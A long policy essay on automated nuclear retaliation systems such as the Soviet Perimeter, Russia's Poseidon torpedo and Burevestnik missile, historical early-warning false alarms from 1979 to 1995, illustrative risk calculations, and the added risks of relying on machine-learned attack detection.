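Progress seems to be slow. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The one nuclear use they named was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* gives a more urgent warning that integration is already under way and the safety frameworks are missing. The two accounts can both be true, since a low priority for the Pentagon can still involve a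 lot of software.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from the same month, describes a less discussed use of AI, in systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch and find ways to stop the missiles on the ground. The military is increasingly using AI for this approach, known as "left of launch". Even if a person approves every strike, the pressure to act comes earlier, when the enemy hasn't fired anything and may not intend to.

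Lowther and McGiffin are still the best-known advocates of automating the response itself. In March 2024 they published *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, which had also published their original article.

### Very capable AI as a reason to build one

A newer argument concerns what an enemy's AI might do. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It discusses the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligent AI could use advanced sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. A country that did this would soon be the only nuclear power.

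AI-guided drones could also make it easier to kill a country's leaders in a decapitation strike. This became less hypothetical during the 2026 war on Iran, when American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader and much of the security cabinet, according to The New Republic. The magazine credits AI with making the intelligence so precise. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but nuclear-armed governments will have noticed how its leaders were killed.

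Goldstein and Salib think a frightened state might give more people launch authority or build a dead hand. The dead hand they describe, much like the early Perimeter design that the Soviets reportedly dropped, would fire automatically unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. A state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter, which is close to Kahn's doomsday machine. Goldstein and Salib don't recommend such measures, which they call extraordinarily dangerous.

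They also doubt that the threat is as great as Aschenbrenner believes. The weapons are not networked, their basic technology is old, and seawater limits how far away a submarine can be detected by its engine noise. They are less confident about the systems that transmit launch orders, which advanced AI might be able to hack.

A dead hand would solve only part of the problem. It could help if an enemy killed the leaders but left the missiles intact, though not if AI had found and destroyed the missiles. And if an enemy's AI could break into the launch network, the dead hand would be another target.

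States may act before they know how serious the danger is. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani warn that fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt. During such a window, a dead hand might look attractive if it were quicker to build than new submarines. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that rivals would probably not have good enough intelligence on one another to tell when one of them had reached superintelligence. A nervous government could therefore automate its retaliation years before the AI it feared existed.

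### Would leaders give up the decision?

Singer thinks the worry is misplaced because no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. He argues that elected politicians are confident in their own judgement and that voters would punish anyone who proposed giving the decision to AI. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders, he argues, are even less willing to share power, and in China the authority to launch belongs to one man. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This study is weak evidence, since China would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

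A reader commenting on Singer's article raised the obvious counterexample, Perimeter. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* takes much the same view as Singer but concedes that the Soviet system shows this view does not always hold.

Singer's argument works well against what Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, because their system would take the decision from a president who was alive and able to make it. The argument is much weaker against a true dead hand, which takes over only when the leader is dead or cut off and has no power left to guard. Eisenhower and the Soviet leadership both prepared for that situation, although the Soviet high command reportedly rejected designs with no human crew.

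## Poseidon and other nuclear weapons that steer themselves

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, is an autonomous delivery vehicle, which means it carries a nuclear weapon to its target without a crew or continuous commands. Perimeter is a system for sending a launch order. The two are easy to confuse because commentators use the word "doomsday" for both, but a leader who would never let a computer start a nuclear war might still let a weapon steer itself once people have launched it.

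Poseidon automates only guidance, which is part of the last of the six functions in a launch. People would still decide to retaliate, and a submarine crew would fire the torpedo. Retaliation with Poseidon would therefore not be automatic, however independently the torpedo operates after launch.

Ballistic missiles also guide themselves after launch, using motion sensors and sometimes the stars, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Poseidon differs mainly in that it would guide itself for longer.

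A country could combine an automated launch system with a weapon that steers itself. The military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia that a Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and set off when it received a signal, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). If a dead hand sent that signal with nobody able to refuse, the retaliation would be automatic, just as it would be with a missile in a silo. Russia has not announced any link between Poseidon and Perimeter.

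### From a television leak to a presidential speech

In November 2015 the Russian television channel NTV showed, apparently by accident, a page from a document about a secret "oceanic multi-purpose system" called Status-6. The CIA reportedly thought the leak was deliberate, which would make sense for a weapon meant to deter.

Putin confirmed the weapon's existence on 1 March 2018, in the speech annotated in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. He described an unmanned vehicle that could cross oceans at extreme depths, several times faster than a submarine, and attack coastal targets or groups of ships. He said its reactor was 100 times smaller than a submarine's and could reach full power 200 times faster. A public vote later named the weapon Poseidon.

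Most of the figures in circulation are estimates or Russian claims. Business Day's *Putin keen to show Russia remains a major military power* (2025) notes that there are few confirmed details. The main ones, including those in Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, are:

| Property | Reported figure | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 metres (凤凰网) or 24 metres (Nilsen) | Reports disagree |
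| Top speed | 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 km/h (凤凰网) | The Pentagon reportedly estimates about 56 knots |
| Depth | 1,000 metres (Nilsen) | Russia has published no test results |
| Range | 10,000 kilometres (Nilsen); others say unlimited | Russia has not said how far any test vehicle travelled |
| Warhead | 2 megatons or more, with some guesses near 100 | Putin said only "massive nuclear ordnance" |

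The claims about the warhead's effects are the least believable. Boltenkov said it would send a tsunami over any enemy's coast, and some Russian accounts describe a wave 500 metres high. But an explosion pushes water out in every direction, so the wave shrinks faster with distance than a large natural tsunami, which travels mostly along one path. A warhead of several megatons in a harbour would destroy the city even without a tsunami.

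Putin also called the vehicle quiet, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that the naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this. Russian designers reportedly estimated that sonar could detect a Poseidon moving at 55 km/h from only 2 to 3 kilometres away. According to one published calculation, the distance is 43 kilometres at 93 km/h. A commander who wanted the torpedo to arrive undetected would probably have to send it slowly.

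### The 2025 test and what has happened since

On 29 October 2025, while visiting wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital, Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. TASS's *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers’ heroism* quotes him as saying that for the first time a submarine had launched Poseidon using the vehicle's booster motor and its reactor had then started and powered it "for a certain period of time". He called the test a huge success and said nobody could intercept the weapon.

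If he was telling the truth, the hardest piece of engineering works. But he did not say how long the reactor ran, how far the vehicle went or whether it navigated to a destination, so his statement is weak evidence that the weapon can cross an ocean.

Putin has also been inconsistent about how close Poseidon is to service. In November 2025, he announced that Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile were ready for deployment (Cole, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, 2026). But in July 2026 he told sailors that Poseidon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to the state news agency РИА Новости (*Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство*, 2026). The later statement is more believable, because Putin likes to show off his weapons and has little reason to understate their progress.

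The Belgorod, a converted cruise-missile submarine, has carried Poseidon for tests. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built specially for it, can reportedly carry six. The navy was supposed to get her in 2020, but the shipyard launched her only in November 2025. Nilsen, citing Russian military blogs, reports that she first put to sea on 17 August 2026. Work on a second submarine of the class, the Orenburg, began in 2025, and a third is planned. The experts Izvestia consulted expect the navy to receive the Khabarovsk within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

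At the end of 2026, Poseidon is in testing. Russia might be able to fire one from the Belgorod in an emergency, but it has no regular force of them.

### Burevestnik

Putin announced the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik in the same speech. A small reactor is supposed to keep it flying low for thousands of kilometres, so that it can go around radars and interceptors. He said then that a test in late 2017 had succeeded. Cole reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes.

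*Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that a prototype exploded on an offshore platform at the Nyonoksa test site in northern Russia on 8 August 2019, killing five scientists. Reactor-powered weapons can endanger the people of the country that owns them even in peacetime.

The missile performed better in a test on 21 October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said it flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, an average of about 930 km/h. That is roughly the speed of an airliner, so a 10,000-kilometre flight would take nearly 11 hours. After the test, Putin said the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Putin’s ‘unbeatable’ nuclear-powered missile has several serious drawbacks* (2025), called it a complex and therefore error-prone way to deliver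 a warhead.

Unlike Poseidon, Burevestnik flies through air, so in principle it can receive satellite signals and radio commands throughout its flight, if the satellites and transmitters survive.

### Alone under water

Seawater blocks satellite navigation signals almost as soon as a vehicle submerges. A Poseidon would have to estimate its position from its own motion, and small errors in that estimate build up. If the error grew by 2 kilometres a day (an illustrative figure), the torpedo would be 9 kilometres off course after four and a half days. It could correct this by comparing the seabed with a stored map, or by rising to get a satellite fix, which would risk detection. An error of a few kilometres matters less with a very large warhead, unless the torpedo has to find a narrow harbour entrance.

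Communication is just as limited, because radio would not reach a vehicle at 1,000 metres. Very low frequency signals reach only some tens of metres down. Extremely low frequency signals go deeper, but they carry only a few characters in several minutes and need huge transmitters on land, which an enemy would try to destroy early in a war.

So Poseidon must handle whatever happens on the way, but it is unclear how sophisticated its responses are. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites a Russian article suggesting that it might use AI to evade submarine hunters, and Sutton's reply that its routes will probably be simple and fairly direct, because simple routes are reliable. Sutton's view seems more plausible for a weapon that has to work the first time.

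The crew can enter a city's position before launch, but a group of warships could move hundreds of kilometres while the torpedo was under way. To hit them, the torpedo would need either fresh instructions or the ability to search for ships itself. A torpedo that chose its own target could hit the wrong one, or even a third country. In 2019 Horowitz and his co-authors found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own targets.

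### Can anyone call it back?

Russia has not said whether a Poseidon can receive a recall order. Recall is difficult to add because it needs a radio link, which an enemy could try to jam or hack, but without a link Russia could not stop the weapon after launch. General Thomas Power, who once commanded America's bombers and missiles, objected to recall and self-destruct mechanisms for a similar reason. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, quotes his fear that agents who knew about such a mechanism could "dud" the weapons.

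A designer could make a torpedo like Poseidon stop unless it received a message to continue. This would be much safer after a mistaken launch. But after a decapitation strike, when a second-strike weapon has to work, there might be nobody left to send the message, and the torpedo would stop. Designers who want to guarantee retaliation therefore have a reason to build a torpedo that keeps going without a message.

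A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but it arrives in about half an hour, so there is little time for anyone to change their mind. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* calculates that even at 70 knots on the most direct route, Poseidon would need more than a day and a half to reach New York.

### A ceasefire with a torpedo at sea

Suppose that during a nuclear war a Russian submarine fires one Poseidon at New York from 6,000 kilometres away. It travels at 55 km/h to stay quiet, so it will arrive after 109 hours. At hour 30, with both countries badly damaged, the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The torpedo has 4,350 kilometres and 79 hours to go. (All the numbers in this scenario are illustrative.)

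Russia can stop the vehicle if it comes up to receive orders and a transmitter has survived to send them. Otherwise, the Russian government has to decide whether to tell the Americans about it.

Warning the Americans would help a great deal. They could start to evacuate the city and send ships to guard its approaches. Hunting the torpedo in the open ocean would be much harder. At hour 40 it should be 2,200 kilometres along its route, but if its speed were off by 10% it could be 220 kilometres ahead of or behind that point, and sonar might detect it only within 3 kilometres. But the Americans might take the warning as blackmail, or decide that Russia had never meant to stop fighting.

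Silence would be worse, because if the warhead exploded three days into the ceasefire, the Americans would have no way to tell that it was launched before the agreement, and the war could start again. Ballistic missiles hardly pose this problem, since any missile in the air at the ceasefire would land within half an hour and both sides would probably recognise it as part of the fighting.

Because the torpedo travels slowly, a government that launched it by mistake would have days to warn the target. But if a dead hand had launched it after the leaders' deaths, their successors might not know to warn anyone.

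### What Poseidon adds to the missiles Russia has

Putin presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had limited until the United States left it in 2002. He argued that if these defences kept growing, they could eventually intercept all of Russia's missiles. They are mainly meant to stop weapons on ballistic paths, so a torpedo would pass underneath them.

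Russia arguably doesn't need Poseidon to get past missile defences, because its missiles already can. Putin himself said in the speech that all of Russia's intercontinental missiles carried highly effective systems for beating missile defence. James Mattis, then the American defence secretary, said Poseidon did not change the strategic balance, since Russia could already hit coastal cities with missiles.

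The Russian worry is stronger if American defences only have to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that Russia has 1,000 warheads and the defences stop 90% of those fired. A full launch would still put 100 on target. But if only 2% of the arsenal survived a surprise attack, which is close to the gloomiest Soviet estimate, Russia could fire 20 warheads and 2 would arrive. Six torpedoes that no defence could stop would then matter quite a lot.

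But they would also have to survive the first strike. With one or two carrier submarines, Russia might often have none at sea, and an attacker could destroy them in port. More ballistic-missile submarines on patrol, or better decoys on their missiles, would address the same worry with technology Russia already has.

Poseidon also can't reach inland command posts or missile fields, so Horowitz and his co-authors judged that it would improve Russia's deterrent only marginally, though it could matter more against a country with most of its important targets on the coast. Their judgment seems right for the United States today, but American planners would have to take Poseidon more seriously if their missile defences became much better.

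As with Perimeter, a leader who trusted Poseidon to reach its target would have less reason to launch on warning, but Russia would get that benefit only if it had a dependable force at sea.

### Which treaties apply

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted only intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, so it did not cover torpedoes or ground-launched cruise missiles, whatever their range. Either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's joint commission, but the other did not have to accept limits on it.

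Kaushal suggested in 2025 that Moscow might use Burevestnik as a bargaining chip in talks over New START. The treaty expired in February 2026, so its limits no longer apply even to the older missiles. A ban on automatic launch would not cover Poseidon either, if people ordered its launch.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which Russia has joined, forbids countries to place nuclear weapons, or structures for launching them, on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. This would prohibit a version of Poseidon stationed on the seabed beyond that limit. The treaty does not restrict submarines or torpedoes that move through the water, so it allows a Poseidon to be carried on board the Khabarovsk or to travel across the Atlantic.

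The reported seabed launcher for Poseidon would violate the Seabed Treaty if Russia installed it on the floor of the open ocean. But Russia could legally put it within 12 miles of its own coast, where its navy could also guard it more easily.

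## How an automatic system could fire by mistake

A dead hand that mistakenly registered an attack could launch a whole missile force, which would arrive in half an hour. If a Russian crew launched a Poseidon torpedo by mistake, the government would have days to warn the target. No country has published a failure record for a dead hand. The closest evidence is the record of early-warning systems, which also pass sensor readings through computers to officers with minutes to act.

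### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, deals with odd signals constantly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, records 147 occasions in eighteen months, or about two a week, when duty officers had to confer about a possible threat to North America. Four times in that period, they brought in more senior people. Nobody had ever called the final type of conference, which includes the president.

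Two of those four alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980, a missile launched in a Soviet training exercise briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

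The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. NORAD was testing software on the computers that handled live warnings, and simulated data for a huge Soviet attack got into the live system. The warning appeared at all four main command centres with every sign of an all-out attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), former White House staff member Robert Gates writes that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

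On 3 June 1980 a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts had caused the false warning. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. Officers recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

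On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as an American missile launch, then as four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

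A real rocket caused the alarm of 25 January 1995. Scientists had launched it from Norway to study the northern lights, but on Russian radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. Even a single missile could have worried them, because a high-altitude nuclear explosion might blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

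Sources disagree about how dangerous this was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and that the Russians recognised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin and rated the danger 3 out of 10. Podvig's *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) points out that Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

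The table compares these alarms under three simple launch rules, with nobody able to intervene.

| Alarm | What the equipment showed | What people knew | Fire on any attack warning | Fire if satellites and radars agree | Fire after nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A full-scale attack | The sensors had detected no launches | Launch | Depends on where the rule gets its data | No launch |
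| June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | The sensors showed nothing and the command posts disagreed | Launch | Depends on where the rule gets its data | No launch |
| September 1983 | Five missiles | Five was too few, and radar showed nothing | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| January 1995 | One rocket | It was not heading for Russia | Launch | Uncertain, since both might detect a real rocket | No launch |

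Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree guards well against a faulty sensor, but *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper by Barrett, explains that it does not stop errors that arise outside the sensors. In 1979 and 1980, the errors arose in computers and communications equipment. An automatic system connected directly to the satellites and radars would have done nothing, but one connected to NORAD's messages could have launched.

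Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are reasonable, since starting a bomber's engines is premature if nobody is attacking, but crews can switch them off again.

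However, this record is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks, because every alarm was false. An officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack while they were still looking for the source of the stray data. The record shows that people can stop false alarms, but not how often they would miss a real one.

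### Waiting for explosions

None of these alarms would have set off Perimeter, even if it had been in service and switched on, because it required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Yarynich made this point in its defence. Geese can look like a warhead on radar, but Thompson writes that confirming an explosion at home is far easier than confirming a launch on another continent. This is a strong argument against the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, which would have acted on the kind of data that misled people in 1979 and 1980.

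A false missile warning could still lead a leader to switch on a dead hand. Chatham House notes that if Petrov had passed on his warning as genuine, it could have led to a preliminary command that prepared the Soviet launch network to receive an order. A false alarm can thus remove one safeguard, leaving fewer to stop a second fault from causing a launch.

Good relations between countries offer only limited protection. Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that a severe enough accident could immediately change how leaders see the situation, even if they would normally disbelieve a warning in peacetime. For example, a nuclear explosion at a Russian base would start a crisis even if there had been no tension beforehand.

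### An illustrative calculation

A false launch by a dead hand like Perimeter requires three things to coincide. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is:

- a 5% chance each year of a crisis in which leaders switch the system on
- a 1% chance that the system falsely registers a nuclear attack during that crisis
- a 2% chance that its links to the leadership are down at the same time

If these are independent, the yearly chance of a false trigger is:

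0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Over fifty years, this comes to about 1 in 2,000. Most people would probably accept that risk if the system prevented even one nuclear war.

But one event could defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose that whatever produces the false explosion signal often cuts the links too, so that the 2% becomes 50%:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000

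A risk of 1 in 4,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 80 over fifty years. It is 25 times the risk with independent safeguards, 1 in 100,000 a year, even though the sensors are just as reliable. A crew that refused to launch half the time would halve either risk, to 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 200,000 a year. In this example, keeping the safeguards independent reduces the risk much more than adding such a crew.

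The 5% could also be too low, depending on what counts as a crisis. Hines and colleagues record Kataev as saying that his department had considered the early 1980s "a crisis period, a pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night. He did not say that Perimeter had been on all that time, but if the generals saw things the same way, they might have left a dead hand on for years. If the system were always on and the other two figures were unchanged, the yearly risk would be 1 in 5,000 if the failures were independent and 1 in 200 with the common cause.

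### One cause for both signals

Perimeter's different kinds of sensor would not help prevent a mistaken launch if the fault were in a computer that combined their readings, particularly if the same computer also monitored the communication links.

Training could also cause a mistaken launch. Crews rehearsing the use of a dead hand have to simulate nuclear explosions and dead communication lines together. If that simulated data got into the live system, as training data did at NORAD in November 1979, it would meet both conditions for firing.

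Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together made the system register the start of a war. A single disaster can cause several of these. In 2011 an earthquake and the tsunami it caused cut the power at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Such a disaster would still not produce the flash or blast wave of a nuclear explosion, so good sensors should be able to distinguish it from an attack.

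A conventional attack on command posts is more worrying, because it would probably come during a war, when the system was already on. The bombs would cut links, shake the ground and create blast waves. They would not normally release radiation, but they might if they hit a reactor or a store of warheads. Barrett describes a scenario in which NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts during a war in Ukraine, and Russian leaders misread NATO's intentions and unexpectedly treat the bombing as grounds for using nuclear weapons. If a dead hand were switched on, the bombing could bring a launch closer even if Russian leaders understood those intentions correctly.

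A single nuclear explosion, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, is harder to guard against because the sensors would correctly detect it. An explosion at a remote base would probably leave the leadership's communication links intact, in which case Perimeter was supposed to wait. A terrorist bomb in Moscow might destroy both the leadership and its communications. A system that only checked for explosions and working links could not distinguish this from an American decapitation strike, and would retaliate against whichever country its designers had chosen. Barrett considers nuclear terrorism less likely than other events to cause false alarms in early-warning systems. But those systems detect missiles, so the comparison is of little use in assessing a dead hand, which detects explosions.

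A cyberattack could also meet both conditions if an intruder faked the sensor readings and cut the links, but that would be difficult on an isolated military network. A more plausible danger is that a government breaks into Russian communications during a crisis only to disrupt them, without knowing that a dead hand monitors the same lines. That would make lost links more likely but would not create a false explosion signal.

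Podvig explains that accidents like these are hard to prevent because the sequence of events in a false warning is essentially the same as in a real attack, and everything else works normally. Designers can anticipate and block an unauthorised launch, whose sequence probably differs from that of a real attack. More safeguards may not help. Podvig argues that upgrading Russia's early-warning system would be more likely to increase the risk of an accidental launch than to reduce it. One possible reason is that leaders would be readier to act on a system they trusted.

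### The break-even condition

A dead hand could still be worth these risks if it deterred enough attacks. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack without it, *b* the chance with it, and *f* the yearly chance of a false launch that it adds. It lowers the total chance of nuclear war only if:

*a* − *b* > *f*

It has to prevent more deliberate attacks than it adds false launches. The table uses the false-trigger figures above and two illustrative values for *a*.

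| False launches added | Attacks it must prevent if *a* is 1 in 1,000 | Attacks it must prevent if *a* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year (independent failures) | More than 1% | More than 10% |
| 1 in 4,000 a year (common cause) | More than 25% | Cannot break even |

In the bottom right-hand case, the dead hand would cause more wars than it could prevent. The less likely a deliberate attack is, the harder it is to justify the system. It would also have to prevent attacks that were not already deterred by submarines and other forces able to survive a first strike, and such attacks would come mainly in severe crises.

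Comparing only the number of wars a dead hand might prevent with the number it might cause overstates its value. A war that began with a false launch could be more destructive than one that began with a surprise attack, because neither side would have lost any weapons yet. And if deterrence failed anyway, the dead hand would add the deaths from retaliation. The wars it prevents therefore need to outnumber the wars it causes by a comfortable margin.

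The best counterargument is that a dead hand might also prevent accidents, by letting a leader wait instead of launching on warning. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis each year, a 1% chance that a crisis produces a convincing false missile warning, and a 10% chance that a leader without a dead hand would launch in response. This comes to an average of 1 accidental war in 20,000 years. Perimeter would be worth having for safety alone if it made every leader wait, because it would prevent that war and, provided its failures were independent, add only 1 false trigger in 100,000 years.

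If one event could both imitate an attack and cut the links, however, Perimeter would add five times as many false launches as it prevented. Even with a crew that refused half the time, it would add two and a half times as many. The case for Perimeter as a safety device therefore depends on whether such an event is possible, and outsiders do not have the wiring diagrams they would need to check.

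### The defence and its critics

Yarynich defended Perimeter on the grounds that it stayed dormant until a crisis, required several conditions to be met, and left the last step to a person. Together, these safeguards make it far safer than a machine that launches whenever a radar signals incoming missiles.

Blair wrote in 1993 that the risk of an accidental launch by the system was "impossible to know, but it clearly increases in a nuclear crisis." Keeping a dead hand switched off in peacetime reduces its average risk, but it will be on when a conventional strike or a cyberattack is most likely. Blair wanted both countries to take all their nuclear forces off alert and store the warheads separately from the missiles. That would protect against a false order from a machine or a general, but it would also prevent the fast retaliation a dead hand is meant to provide.

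The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the NORAD alarms, and his criticism applies to the idea that an automatic system is safe if it must meet enough conditions before it fires. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper problems in the command system's design. He thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator, and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He also thought the same faults could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

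NORAD's history supports him. Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of money. After the alarm they found $16 million for a separate test centre, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Less than three months later, the chip failed in a different part of the system. The auditors counted 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions in the system, so faults could occur in many other places.

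Harold Brown, the defence secretary, also told Carter in 1980 that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would keep it from leading to anything irreversible. This was a fair claim about the American system, in which officers could telephone one another and check the sensors, but Perimeter's crew would have had much less information for judging an alert.

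### What an isolated crew could judge

A crew that refuses to launch half the time, whether or not an attack is real, halves the false launches but also halves the extra chance of retaliation that the dead hand provides. In the earlier crisis example, this crew would cut the chance of retaliation from 95% to 77.5%, too low to deter the attacker. To be useful, a crew has to refuse more often when the attack is not real than when it is.

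Petrov and the officers at NORAD could recognize false alarms because they had other information. Petrov had radar reports and knew that the satellites were unreliable, and the NORAD officers could compare screens at several command posts. A Perimeter crew receives launch authority because its communication lines are dead, so it has already lost its best way of checking whether an attack is real.

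Suppose, again for illustration, that in a crisis there is a 1% chance of a real decapitation strike, which always produces both signals. If false explosion signals and lost links are independent, a crew that sees both can be about 98% sure that the attack is real. With the common cause, it can be only about 67% sure. If the chance of a real strike is 0.1%, a crew that sees the same two signals can be about 83% sure if the false signals are independent and about 17% sure with the common cause.

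The officers might still have a few clues. Hundreds of explosions across the country would be hard to explain as anything but an attack, whereas a single one could be an accident. If the lines had failed hours before the explosion, an ordinary fault would be more plausible. A cheap radio that could pick up foreign news broadcasts would also be very useful. But none of these is conclusive. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger than five missiles, and the same reasoning could mislead a Perimeter crew, because a decapitation strike might involve only a few warheads.

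Waiting would help, though less than it helped Petrov, who knew within about half an hour that he was right because no missiles landed. For a crew in a bunker, silence on the line could mean a broken cable or a destroyed city. More time would at least allow someone to repair the cable. If the attack was real, some missiles in silos might be lost during the wait, but submarines and mobile missiles would be more likely to survive.

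Whether officers would wait depends on their training. After the 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater asked whether checklists could cover every possible situation, and whether controllers were learning to balance them with sound judgement. During a crisis, a terrorist bomb in Moscow could satisfy every item on the Perimeter checklist that Hoffman describes, and an officer who followed the list exactly would launch.

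## What AI adds to the risk of losing control

Anyone who read Perimeter's checklist could have found the flaw in it years before a crisis. If engineers instead trained an AI to recognise an attack, they would have no checklist to read and might learn of a similar flaw only when the system launched missiles.

### Written rules and learned ones

A trigger with fixed rules compares measurements with limits that its designers chose, such as a minimum strength for the blast wave. The designers of a machine-learning system instead collect examples labelled "attack" or "no attack", and a training program adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels.

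An engineer can in principle follow ordinary code from input to output. An advanced learned system consists of a vast set of parameters, and people generally can't work out from them what rules the system follows, as Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The system learns correlations, and the wrong ones may still work in training. Suppose every attack in the training data came from a simulator that spaced its radar readings at exactly regular intervals. A system could get a perfect score by looking for regular intervals, but it might then miss a real attack or mistake an exercise for one.

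An AI built to detect a nuclear missile attack would have to be trained on simulated data, because no country has ever suffered one. If it were trained only on past alarms, it would learn to classify every alarm as false, because all of them were false. Perimeter's designers had an easier problem because they needed to recognise nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union had set off hundreds in tests.

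Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decisions. In a crisis, bombers might disperse, submarines leave port and both sides jam satellites, all in the same week. A learned system trained on peacetime records can give wrong answers with high confidence when its inputs are this unfamiliar. A fixed rule may also give the wrong answer in a crisis, but engineers can work out beforehand what that answer will be.

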